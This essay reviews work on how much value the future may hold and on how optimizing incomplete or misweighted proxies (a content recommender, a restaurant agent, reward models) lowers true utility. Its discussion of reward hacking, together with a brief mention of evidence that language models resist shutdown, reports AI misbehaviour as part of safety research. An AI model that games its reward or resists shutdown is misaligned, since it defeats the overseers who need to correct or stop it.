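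Some views, such as total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, place no upper limit on value. On these views, twice the resources can produce about twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilization that never left the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the available value. Even settling all of them would not be enough if the best way to use a given amount of matter and energy is far better than nearly all others, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think is probably the case. Part of their evidence is a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The survey is weak evidence for a claim about every possible kind of mind. But on these views, the number of galaxies alone makes common-sense utopia only a tiny fraction as good as the best feasible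 future.

Unbounded views of this kind also imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. This is one reason to put a ceiling on value, but a ceiling on the value of the whole universe changes very little in practice. The universe is probably so large, and contains so many other civilizations, that humanity can change the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is almost straight over such a small range, so value still rises almost linearly with what humanity adds. An easygoing view needs a ceiling on the difference that humanity makes, low enough that a modest civilization can get close to it.

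Even then, the result depends on how the view counts bad things. Suppose one star system of good lives is worth 0.5, two are worth 0.75, three are worth 0.875, and so on toward a limit of 1, while star systems of bad lives have the corresponding negative values, with a limit of −1. A civilization fills 10^22 star systems, and two of them contain only bad lives. If the view applies the limits to good and bad lives separately, the good lives are worth almost 1 and the bad ones −0.75, for a total of about 0.25. Two bad star systems out of 10^22 are enough to prevent a mostly-great future. If the view instead subtracts the bad lives from the good ones before applying the limit, the total is almost 1.

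Only the version that subtracts first is easygoing, and it has two problems. If millions of galaxies of good lives were exactly balanced by bad ones, this version would count the future as no better than extinction, yet adding one star system of common-sense utopia would make the whole future mostly great. If the value of bad futures has no lower limit, the view may also favor human extinction, because a small chance of an extremely bad future outweighs a large chance of a very good one. A commenter on the summary suggested multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off, so that one more happy galaxy would hardly change the total. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar theory, and agreed that it avoids the first problem, but expected it to make near-term extinction look very positive.

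These problems are evidence against easygoing views, but weaker evidence than they first appear, because every view on the list, including the linear ones, has some consequence that most people would reject. The summary also mentions impossibility theorems in population ethics, which show that no theory can satisfy all of a number of principles that seem obvious.

The essay's treatment of moral uncertainty also leaves room for doubt. In one illustration, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded ones. With equal confidence in all three, a plain average gives 0.53, which counts as mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this method because it assumes the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. Astronomers learned around the 1920s that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they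 had thought. Under this method, the discovery should have cut the influence of unbounded views on familiar choices by a factor of over a billion, which seems absurd. The objection is good, but Moorhouse and MacAskill consider alternatives that give different answers about which options are best, and they decline to draw strong conclusions.

### A small fraction of something enormous

A future can score low on this scale and still be wonderful. MacAskill (2025) writes in the introduction to *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, that the improvement from today's world to common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the further improvement to the best feasible future. On a linear view, a future worth 0.0001 of the best is equivalent to about two million galaxies in ideal use, which is vastly better than the present even though it falls far short of what was possible.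 The arithmetic here supports the claim that the future would contain a small fraction of the maximum value, but not Yudkowsky's much stronger claim that it would contain almost nothing of worth.

In the product model, the median future is worth about 2% of the best feasible one, and a quarter of futures are worth at least 7%, so futures don't divide into wonderful and worthless ones. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) also rejects the view that most outcomes are either near-worthless or near-best. The product model's scores cannot be negative, however, so it leaves out the important possibility of a future worse than extinction.

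MacAskill uses the shortfall to argue about priorities. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and a future in which it survives is worth on average 10% of the best feasible one. Removing all risk of extinction would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible value. Perfecting the futures in which humanity survives would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

The researcher Carl Shulman objected in a comment on the summary that if value is the product of many factors, any repair will leave many others wrong. With a hundred independent factors the mean is 2^−100, and perfecting ten of them raises it about a thousandfold, to only 2^−90. Shulman thought there was more to gain by protecting the worlds in which greater wealth, better knowledge and better bargaining would fix most problems together. MacAskill agreed about a hundred factors but not necessarily about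 five, where perfecting four would raise the mean to 0.5. The case for making good futures better is therefore strongest if there are few factors, and neither knows how many there are. The summary names 13 issues on which future people could go wrong, including population ethics, discount rates and the allocation of space resources. If each were an independent factor, the mean would be about 0.0001.

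### Aiming at a narrow target

Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but airplanes are common because engineers aimed at flight. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) uses this comparison to warn against a hasty reading of the first essay, since a future that would rarely come about undirected may still be easy to reach for people who aim for it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will come to agree on what is best and act on it. People now agree that health and wealth are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Advanced technology would let people follow their different ideals much further than they can today, and their differences could grow as a result, just as two people who set out from the same spot are still close after 10 meters but may be very far apart after 100 miles. Even two committed utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are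 best, like the two bliss-seekers in Carlsmith's example.

They put more hope in trade. If most people want common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much wellbeing as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Two groups that both want every galaxy, for different purposes, have much less to offer each other. Threats are another danger. A group could extract concessions by threatening to create things that others find terrible, and carrying out even a few of those threats could destroy much of the future's value.

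These considerations led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's expected value, given survival, from less than 1% of what it might be, the figure in an earlier book, to 5–10%. *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better, Not Just Prevent Extinction* holds that a near-best future requires the right answer to every important moral question, but still puts the chance of such a future at about one in ten, partly because superintelligent AI might help people find the answers. In the five-factor model, which assumes that nobody aims at anything, fewer than 0.2% of futures are near-best.

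What an AI aims at could matter in the same way. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests a good enough way of reasoning about morality is probably a much broader target than a good enough set of values. An AI with a somewhat mistaken way of reasoning might correct it, whereas an AI with somewhat mistaken values would be more likely to preserve them. He doubts companies will build AI that reasons this openly, since they want predictable moral judgments and would rather avoid controversy.

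## A content recommender that measures two of four goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study harm that comes entirely from optimizing a faulty goal, whereas in the five-factor model futures fall short without anyone optimizing one. Their example is a website that ranks videos, articles or posts for its users. The designers care about four attributes: ad revenue (*A*), the quality of people's engagement (*B*), the diversity of the content (*C*) and the well-being of the community (*D*). True utility is the sum *A* + *B* + *C* + *D*.

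Users have limited attention and screens have limited space, so the attributes compete. The model represents this by requiring *A*² + *B*² + *C*² + *D*² to be at most 100. Raising an attribute from 1 to 2 adds 3 to this sum, while raising it from 7 to 8 adds 15. The site maximizes true utility, at 20, by setting all four attributes to 5.

Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers settle for the proxy *A* + *B*. The site uses a chronological or random ranking before any optimization, so diversity and well-being start high. Suppose the starting values are *A* = *B* = 2 and *C* = *D* = 6, and that *A* and *B* then rise or fall together, as do *C* and *D*.

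| Stage | *A* and *B* | *C* and *D* | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| Best state | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Past the best state | 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| Near the end | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

True utility rises at first, partly because the site had resources to spare, and then falls below its starting level. The proxy never falls, but in the last step it gains only 0.14 while diversity and well-being lose a combined 2 points. Most of the harm therefore comes when further optimization barely raises the proxy.

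Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall whichever two attributes the designers choose. The formula treats all four attributes alike, so every pair leads to 14.14. A proxy with three attributes would lead to 17.32, and one with a single attribute to 10. They connect the example to real sites, where they think engagement metrics contribute to clickbait, misinformation and addiction, but the calculation uses no data from those sites.

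Designers can have good reasons for an incomplete objective. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield) compares such an objective to an employment contract. Contracts have gaps because drafters cannot foresee everything, closing a gap takes time and money, and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter. Community well-being is a gap of the last kind if no known method can measure it. Economists also warn that an employer may do better by weakening the rewards for work she can measure, so that her staff do not neglect the work she can't.

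### Why the omitted attributes fall to their floors

The general model allows any number of attributes. Each has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. True utility rises with every attribute, and so does the use of resources, which cannot exceed a fixed limit. The proxy includes only some of the attributes and rises with each one it includes. The optimizer may take any route through the reachable states, as long as it eventually brings the proxy to its highest possible value or arbitrarily close to it.

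Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Theorem 1 that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. To see why, suppose the site settles on a state in which diversity is still above its floor. Reducing diversity a little frees some resources without changing the proxy, which omits diversity. Using those resources to increase ad revenue then raises the proxy, so the optimizer would not have stopped at the supposed final state. At *A* = *B* = 7 and *C* = *D* = 1, for example, cutting diversity to 0.5 frees enough resources to raise revenue to 7.05, which increases the proxy by 0.05 but reduces true utility by 0.45.

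The computer scientist Stuart Russell had made the point informally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and compared the result to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

The theorem replaces Russell's "often" with "always", but only by assuming that the attributes always compete. A referee for the machine learning conference NeurIPS objected that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper didn't make clear how much its result depended on the assumptions of strict increase. On a real site, people might stay longer and see more ads because the community is pleasant. Protecting well-being would then increase revenue, at least up to a point. The model rules this out because, in it, reducing well-being always leaves more resources for revenue.

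The theorem is more general than the example in another way. Neth points out that the proof requires the proxy to increase with the attributes it includes, but doesn't require true utility to increase with them. Suppose users care only about the quality of the articles, and the designers count clicks because people usually click on good articles. If clicks and quality compete for resources, maximizing clicks reduces quality to its minimum, however closely the two were correlated before.

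Reaching the floors need not be a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it may even be optimal, since people might care so little about an attribute that the best possible world has none of it.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The condition, which Neth calls Compactness, concerns the set of states that stay within the resource limit and have true utility of at least *u*, ignoring the floors. For every *u*, however low, this set must include its own boundary and not extend infinitely in any direction. So moving far enough in any one direction eventually exceeds the resource limit or brings true utility below *u*.

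If Compactness holds, maximizing any proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings true utility down to *u* or lower, provided that the omitted attribute's floor is low enough. The set of states worth at least *u* is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy score. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly from there and spending the freed resources on a measured one raises the proxy score, so the new state must be worth less than *u*. An optimizer that keeps raising the proxy score will therefore end up among the states worth less than *u*. The reduction would be impossible if the omitted attribute were already at its floor, which is why the floor must be low enough.

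Diminishing returns tend to produce Compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra true utility from raising it slightly, divided by the extra resources this takes. On the website, sensitivity at level *s* is 1/(2*s*). At the start, revenue has a sensitivity of 1/4 and diversity 1/12, so moving a small amount of resources from diversity to revenue raises true utility. Near the end, with revenue at 7 and diversity at 1, the sensitivities are 1/14 and 1/2, and the same move loses about seven times as much utility as it gains.

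When exchange rates are constant, the result depends on which attribute the proxy omits. Neth gives an example in which *x* + *y* can be at most 5 and true utility is *x* + 2*y*. Giving up a unit of *x* allows another unit of *y*, which adds twice as much utility, so maximizing *y* alone also maximizes true utility, wherever the floors are. Compactness fails because this beneficial exchange could go on forever. Other proxies can still be unsafe here. With a floor of −10 for *y*, maximizing *x* alone leads to *x* = 15 and a true utility of −5.

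Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the website to illustrate Theorem 2, but it cannot show an unlimited loss either. The formula squares diversity, so lowering it from 0 to −3 would use as many resources as raising it to 3, instead of freeing any. The optimizer would therefore stop at zero even if the floor were much lower. The assumption that resource use rises with every attribute holds only at or above zero. The worst possible result with this proxy is 14.14, which is 29% less than the best state.

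### Lower floors and a different formula for value

Neth accepts the proofs but doubts that Compactness explains when proxies fail. One of his objections is that Theorem 2 shows only that maximizing a proxy would lower true utility if some floor were low enough.

Neth's toy example, in which true utility is happiness *x* plus beauty *y* and 2^*x* + 2^*y* can be at most 20, satisfies Compactness. It still allows unlimited losses, because 2^*y* keeps shrinking as *y* falls, leaving room for more happiness. But if beauty can't fall below zero, maximizing happiness from a start at (2, 2) slightly raises true utility, which Neth attributes to the lower bound.

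If beauty's floor is lowered to −10, beauty uses only about 0.001 units, and happiness can rise from 4.25 to 4.32. The optimizer has given up 10 more points of beauty for 0.07 points of happiness, and true utility is −5.68. Any floor below about −0.26 would be enough to turn the gain from (2, 2) into a loss.

The way attributes combine can matter as much as the floor. Put the floor back at zero and let true utility be the product *x* · *y*, like the product of five factors in Moorhouse and MacAskill's model. The best state is still *x* = *y* ≈ 3.32, now worth 11.04. Maximizing happiness leads to exactly the same state as in Neth's original example, with happiness at 4.25 and no beauty, but this state is now worth nothing. (The product makes sense only with floors at zero or above. Otherwise a miserable and ugly world with both attributes at −10 would score 100.)

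| True utility | Floor for beauty | Best state | Result of maximizing happiness | Change from (3, 3) | Change from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 0 | 6.64 | 4.25 | −1.75 | +0.25 |
| *x* + *y* | −10 | 6.64 | −5.68 | −11.68 | −9.68 |
| *x* · *y* | 0 | 11.04 | 0 | −9 | −4 |

So the same omission can lose about a third of the best achievable value, lose all of it, or make the total value negative. Predicting the loss requires knowing how low the missing attribute can go and how much a world without it is worth. People can sometimes learn how low it can go by studying the world, but how much a world without beauty is worth depends on what they value.

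Neth's other objection is that Compactness excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If utility can't fall below zero, then every feasible state has a utility of at least zero, even those in which beauty is at minus a million. The set of these states is unbounded, so Compactness fails. But proxies can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. The product of happiness and beauty also fails Compactness, because if neither attribute has a minimum, both could fall forever while their product rose. Theorem 2 therefore gives no guarantee in the case where the proxy destroys everything.

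Neth puts the sum through a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + *e*^−(*x*+*y*)), which ranks states in the same order but keeps all values between 0 and 1. The proxy again leads away from the best state, but the size of the loss changes a great deal. With a floor of zero, true utility drops from 0.999 in the best state to 0.986, which few people would call a failure, while with a floor of −10 it drops to 0.003.

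### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth replaces Compactness with two conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best reachable state has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. By Theorem 1, maximizing the proxy sends all the omitted attributes to their floors, so under Minimal Balance it cannot lead to a best reachable state. Actual Balance, the more demanding condition, holds if some omitted attribute is currently above its floor and every reachable state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing.

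In the original example, the start at (3, 3) satisfies both conditions. The start at (2, 2) satisfies only Minimal Balance, because a world without beauty can reach 4.25. If true utility is the product of happiness and beauty, any start with some of each satisfies Actual Balance.

Neth illustrates the idea with a university department that maximizes its number of publications. Publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant could be a good trade. But no number of papers makes up for their having no significance at all, and the department would then have done better to change nothing. He also compares attributes to parties bargaining over a fixed budget. A proxy represents only some of the parties, and a fair settlement would hardly leave all the others with nothing.

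Actual Balance is plausible for many attributes, but it comes close to assuming what defenders of fragility want to prove. Whether someone accepts the condition for variety depends on whether they regard Yudkowsky's endlessly repeated experience as worse than today's world. The model doesn't settle that question, but it adds a reason to expect an omitted attribute to reach its floor, which Yudkowsky stipulates when he describes a mind without boredom.

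The condition is also stricter than it needs to be. The proxy made the website worse, lowering its value from 16 to 14.14. But Actual Balance fails for this start, because a site with no diversity, or one with no well-being, could be worth as much as 17.32 if it balanced the other three attributes well. The condition compares the present with every state that lacks the attribute, including states much better than any the proxy would lead to.

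Both conditions depend only on which states are better than which, so people can use them without agreeing on exact numbers. For the same reason, people can use them to determine whether maximizing a proxy does harm, but not how much. Neth needs a numerical scale when he asks whether finding out the true utility function is worth the effort. In his example, with the floor at zero, the proxy's result falls 2.4 units short of the best state, so finding out the true function is worth up to 2.4 units. With a floor of −10, it would be worth up to 12.3 units.

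None of these results shows how soon optimizing a proxy starts to do harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the optimizer as a black box that eventually maximizes the proxy, so the proxy could help for a century or start doing harm on the first day. Neth quotes Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, but adds that it would be foolish to count on dying before the proxy fails. An optimizer with little control over the world may never get near the floors, though he thinks it unwise to rely on that.

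### Freezing, updating and stopping

The most direct remedy is to prevent the optimizer from changing anything its objective leaves out. If the website must keep diversity and well-being at 6, the best it can do is raise revenue and engagement quality to 3.74 each. True utility then rises from 16 to 19.48, close to the maximum of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when the omitted attributes are fixed, every gain on a suitably chosen proxy is an equal gain in true utility.

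They admit that it is hard to make a system avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Neth doubts that anyone can hold an attribute constant without being able to measure it. One referee pointed out that the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the optimizer. If a tree is growing and its height isn't part of the proxy, a system that has to keep everything else constant must keep cutting the tree back. Holding the omitted attributes constant therefore works only where the optimizer is the sole source of change.

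Another remedy is to check the system regularly and change the proxy or switch the system off. Checking is not enough if the system may be wasteful. In the worst case, it could wipe out a site's diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the first check, and the only sure protection would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the optimizer is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only when doing so allows it to improve a measured one.

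The designers should then choose the attributes with the highest sensitivities as the proxy. Near the current state, an efficient optimizer that improves this proxy also improves true utility. At the website's start, the most sensitive attributes are revenue and engagement quality, so *A* + *B* is the right proxy. It stops being right when all four attributes reach 5 and their sensitivities are equal, and the mistake in the original example was to keep using it after that.

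Updating like this can stall before it reaches the best state. Suppose the proxy can include only two attributes and the site is at *A* = *B* = *C* = 4 and *D* = 7, with a true utility of 19. The first three attributes are tied for the highest sensitivity, so no choice of two is guaranteed to help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell solve this by combining both remedies. The proxy includes the most and least sensitive attributes, here perhaps revenue and well-being, and the system trades some well-being for revenue while keeping the other attributes constant. Repeating this with a new pair each time leads to the best state if people check often enough for the pace of change, returns diminish in the right way, and nothing prevents people from updating the proxy.

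But this remedy adds well-being to the proxy, and the designers left it out because they could hardly measure it. Neth objects more generally that if people could measure every attribute, they would have little reason to use proxies. Sensitivities are even harder to obtain because they depend on the true utility function. A referee observed that designers who knew this function could give it to the system directly. Using several proxies at once, a technique from machine learning, helps only if they don't all miss the same thing.

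Neth's more modest suggestion, which he calls chill optimization, is to use the best available proxy and stop when things start getting worse. People would need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not its exact value. Detecting a decline early is valuable, but the timing needn't be perfect. On the website, stopping at the right moment gives a true utility of 20. Stopping a little late, with revenue and engagement quality at 6, gives 19.48, while waiting until they reach 7 gives 16.

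A decline can be hard to notice because some of the harm may be delayed or affect things nobody tracks. Even an obvious decline may have another cause, such as a natural disaster or sabotage by someone else, and the proxy could still be doing good. In public policy, legal or institutional obstacles could keep a failing measure in place. With AI, people have to be able to switch the system off. Neth mentions some evidence that language models resist shutdown, although it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks shutdown is arguably an easier problem than building an ideal proxy for every situation.

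He is more critical of the idea that coherence could replace a proxy, so that nobody would need to write down a utility function. Decision theorists have proved that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms behaves as if it maximized some utility function. But the axioms don't restrict its goals, so an AI could obey all of them and still kill everyone.

Designers can also limit how capable the optimizer is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a different model, that a sufficiently capable maximizer of a proxy causes catastrophe, which is worse than the result of acting with no information about the true goal, unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits of information about that goal. Yet however few bits the designers can supply, some proxy improves on the present if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. This fits the website example, where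 the same proxy first helped and then did harm. A learned model does not meet the requirement just by having many parameters, because the bits must be information about what people value.

### What a learned model would have to lack

All of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results concern a proxy that omits some attribute completely, so that changing only that attribute leaves the proxy score exactly the same. Giving the attribute too little weight is a different error. In Neth's example with a floor of −10, optimizing the proxy *x* + 0.01*y* would lower beauty only to about −2.3, and true utility would be about 2 instead of −5.68. A utility of 2 is still poor, and Cross and colleagues treat tradeoff proxies like this one separately.

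The website's designers could satisfy the assumption just by writing *A* + *B*. A reward model has no such list of attributes, so it is less obvious what an omission would be. Something people care about would have to make no difference to the score, either directly or through anything in the text correlated with it. That could happen if the text contains no sign of it. A network that scores one answer at a time has no information about how a community fares over the following year, except to the extent that the answer makes some outcomes more likely.

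A reward model is less likely to omit an attribute completely when that attribute does appear in its pretraining text. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that earns its reward only by moving boxes and so ignores a vase in its path. Human contracts have similar gaps, but culture and law supply many of the missing terms, and they want AI that can fill gaps in the same way. A reward model that began as a language model was trained on a lot of text about vases and how people feel when someone breaks them. It would have the robot's defect only if its training comparisons never involved vases and nothing it learned from that text affected its score. That seems unlikely for vases and for most familiar values, though a network can contain knowledge that its score doesn't use, and optimization depends only on the score.

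*The Policy Cliff* (2025) applies the same idea to language models by writing the true reward as the training reward plus a missing reward. It proves that a model can be perfect by the training reward and still fall short on the true reward. The proof assumes that some reward is missing, so it doesn't show that this is the case for any given reward model. Researchers can look for a missing reward by changing one attribute of an answer at a time and checking whether the score changes. They would have to include answers as strange as those a strong optimizer finds, because a score that changes with honesty in ordinary answers might not do so in unusual ones.

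## A restaurant agent that measures every goal but weighs them wrongly

Suppose a score learned from broad human data rises with every attribute people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that omitted attributes fall to their minimum values then no longer applies, but the score can still be wrong about how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another. Neth mentions the case of someone who knows that true utility is a weighted sum of two attributes but has no idea what the weights are, and so adds the two together unweighted. Cross and colleagues built on this case and worked out how much harm such a tradeoff proxy can do.

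Cross and colleagues imagine researchers who train an AI until its values pass some test of similarity to human values, then let it optimize the world without further correction. They ask whether an AI with disastrous values could pass, and they answer this for a test that limits how often the AI's scores are wrong, a version of that test that allows small errors, and a guarantee that the AI values every attribute people value.

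### What counts as an optimizer and as a catastrophe

In their definition, an optimizer takes a function that scores states of the world, an initial probability for each state, and a number *k* for optimizing power, and returns new probabilities. At *k* = 0 the probabilities stay the same. As *k* grows, the expected score never falls, and in the limit all the probability moves to states that score as close as you like to the maximum. The definition covers both the exponential reweighting in the example of the two trains and a machine that jumps to the top-scoring state as soon as *k* exceeds zero.

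A scoring function is catastrophic if optimizing it eventually drives expected true utility down to the utility of the worst state. For lesser disasters, Cross and colleagues choose a level η below the best achievable utility and call a function η-catastrophic if optimizing it eventually brings expected true utility to η or lower. If the best state is worth 100 and η is 30, an η-catastrophic function leaves expected true utility at least 70 points below the best state.

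The definition is strict because this has to happen with every optimizer and every set of initial probabilities that gives each state some chance. A score that ranks a wonderful state and a terrible one equally at the top does not count as catastrophic, because some optimizer would pick the wonderful one. The definition also applies only in the limit of unlimited power.

### One wrong state out of four

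The railway junction has four possible outcomes, so a test that allows 25% of the scores to be wrong lets one error through. The table compares two scores that are wrong only about the crash. The catastrophic score gives the crash 1, and the other gives it 0.85. The last two rows show expected true utility when an exponential optimizer starts with equal probabilities and maximizes the score in that column's heading.

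| | True utility | Crash scored 1 | Crash scored 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Expected true utility at *k* = 10 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Expected true utility at *k* = 50 | 0.90 | less than 0.01 | 0.83 |

A test that counts errors cannot distinguish between the two faulty scores, although one leads to a crash and the other eventually leads to the best outcome. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) distinguishes between these errors in language model training. If a bad output outscores the best one, the result can be reward hacking, in which a model scores well while doing badly. A bad output with a middling score can instead slow training, which is why the last column is so far behind at *k* = 10.

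If people regard no state as perfect, one wrong score is enough, so the test must get stricter as the number of states grows. With 20 switches instead of two, there are 1,048,576 configurations, so the permitted error rate would have to be below one in a million.

People who are easier to please are somewhat safer. Scores cannot exceed 1, so an AI that overrates a crash can at most score it equal to a state that people consider perfect. For its scores to count as catastrophic, the AI must also underrate every perfect state. If sending both trains straight were worth 1, the AI would need to get two of the four outcomes wrong. A tie is still dangerous because an exponential optimizer that started with equal probabilities would end up with a 50% chance of a crash, which most people would call a catastrophe even if it doesn't meet the definition.

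### A spike that random tests miss

In the continuous version, a state of the world consists of *n* quantities between 0 and 1, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. True utility and the AI's score both vary continuously and cover the whole range from 0 to 1. The researchers choose a tolerance and an error rate, say 0.01 and one in a million. An AI passes if its score for a randomly drawn state has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being off by more than 0.01.

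Cross and colleagues prove that for any tolerance, error rate and true utility function, some catastrophic score passes the test. Their proof starts with a copy of the true utility function and trims its highest and lowest values by less than the tolerance, so that nothing in the copy reaches 1. It then adds a thin spike that reaches exactly 1 at the worst state, and a thin dip to 0 somewhere else so that the scores cover the full range. If the spike is thin enough, random draws hardly ever land on it. But the tip of the spike is the only state with a score of 1, so every optimizer ends up there, where true utility is 0.

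A thinner spike in the error would still pass a stricter test. Even if the researchers checked the worst state itself, a spike right beside it would do almost as much harm. A limit on the largest error anywhere would rule out tall spikes, but nobody can check every state of the world to confirm that the limit holds.

The proof does not show how much optimization it takes to reach the spike, but a simplified case gives some idea. Suppose that one outcome in a million is worth 0 but scores 1, and that all the others are worth 0.9 and score 0.9. Exponential optimization with *k* = 100 gives the bad outcome a probability of only 2%, and expected true utility is 0.88. At *k* = 200 the probability is 99.8%, and expected true utility is close to 0. If the bad outcome is a million times rarer, one in a trillion, the *k* needed to give it a 50% probability only doubles, from about 138 to about 276.

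Best-of-*n* sampling, by contrast, needs about 700,000 answers for an even chance of drawing the one-in-a-million outcome, and about 700 billion for the one-in-a-trillion outcome. Reinforcement learning would match the exponential formula if it found the exact solution, but it can only reinforce answers that the model writes during training, which may never include one that rare. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly distinguishes the largest overestimate that a type of optimizer could find on a given budget from the one that a particular optimizer will find.

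### A thousand meals that nobody enjoys

The restaurant agent buys ingredients and prepares meals on a fixed budget. Its objective includes the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Better ingredients please customers but cost more, so buying them leaves money for fewer meals.

The Pareto frontier is the set of reachable states in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. Any optimizer of a tradeoff proxy ends up on this frontier, because from any other state it could raise one attribute without lowering the rest, which would increase the proxy. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the attributes are bounded, some tradeoff proxy leads to the frontier point that people like least. In the restaurant, that could be the point where the agent serves as many meals as possible and customer satisfaction is zero.

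A numerical example shows what kind of mistake this takes. Let *M* be the number of meals in hundreds and *S* satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, and suppose that *M*² + *S*² can be at most 100. The table shows the outcome each score leads to, and how much of the best achievable value people lose if true utility is the sum of *M* and *S* or if it is their product.

| Score the agent maximizes | Meals | Satisfaction | Loss if value is *M* + *S* | Loss if value is *M* · *S* |
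|---|---|---|---|---|
| *M* + *S* | 707 | 7.1 | none | none |
| 2*M* + *S* | 894 | 4.5 | 5% | 20% |
| 10*M* + *S* | 995 | 1.0 | 23% | 80% |
| *M* + *S*²/40 | 1,000 | 0 | 29% | 100% |

The last score rises with every increase in satisfaction, yet it has the same result as counting only meals. The first point of satisfaction adds 0.025 to the score but requires serving five fewer meals, which subtracts 0.05. Later points would add more, but never enough to make up for the lost meals.

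Maximizing a weighted sum with positive weights never leads quite that far on this frontier. Near the frontier's end, an agent can provide a little satisfaction while serving almost as many meals, so even one that weighted meals a hundred times as heavily as satisfaction would provide some. As *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) notes, maximizing a sum with positive weights always leads to the frontier, but some points on it may be unreachable with any choice of weights. Cross and colleagues allow any continuous score that rises with every attribute, and some of their worst cases require an oddly shaped score, not just wrong weights. A neural network can learn odd shapes, but training on human comparisons would have to leave it almost indifferent between inedible food and bad food, which seems unlikely if the data include many meals of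 both kinds.

An extreme outcome can also involve only a small loss. Suppose each extra hundred meals always lowers satisfaction by one point, so that *M* + *S* can be at most 10. If true utility is *M* + 1.01*S* and the agent maximizes 1.01*M* + *S*, it will serve 1,000 meals that nobody enjoys. True utility is then 10, while the opposite extreme would have given 10.1. The loss is small because people, according to this utility function, value the two extremes almost equally. A large loss occurs only if the score is far wrong about a trade-off the agent can actually make.

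The frontier still provides some protection. If greeting customers warmly makes them happier without worsening any other attribute, an agent with a tradeoff proxy will do it, while an agent that counts only meals has no reason to. If the attributes did not compete at all, the frontier would be just the best state, and every tradeoff proxy would lead there. The protection is weak when attributes compete strongly and people would hate one end of the frontier.

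Even then, the result is rarely the worst reachable state. A thousand joyless meals are better than five hundred equally joyless ones if people value meals at all. For a tradeoff proxy to be fully catastrophic, the frontier must include a state that doesn't beat any other reachable state on every attribute. Some rhombus-shaped sets of reachable states have such a state at a corner, where every alternative offers more of one attribute and less of the other. Cross and colleagues call this possible but "not terribly natural".

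### Existing is not the same as being likely

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that bad proxies exist. They describe the spike as not particularly natural, and expect most natural scores that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe would require knowing how likely training is to produce each score.

One idea is to treat simpler functions as more likely, since there is evidence that neural networks favor them. A function's simplicity is usually measured by the length of the shortest program that computes it, which depends on the programming language. By choosing a suitable language, you can make the probability of any given function as high or as low as you like. You therefore can't use this idea to determine which functions are likely until someone shows which language matches the way real networks learn.

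By a common definition, a proxy is hackable if it ever ranks a worse way of behaving above a better one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that we can't tell from this whether the behavior a proxy actually produces will be good, bad or catastrophic. Many results about faulty rewards have the same limitation.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimizing a proxy reward eventually lowers the true reward in small artificial worlds, such as grids and random networks of states. They drew a true reward at random, mixed it in varying proportions with an unrelated random reward to make the proxy, and optimized the proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of about 30,000 data points, the true reward rose and then fell. This happened less often when the proxy was closer to the true reward. The figure counts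 small drops as well as large ones and depends on how the researchers chose their worlds and rewards, so it is not an estimate for reward models trained on human judgments. It does show that overoptimization can be common, though not inevitable, even when nobody designs the proxy to fail.

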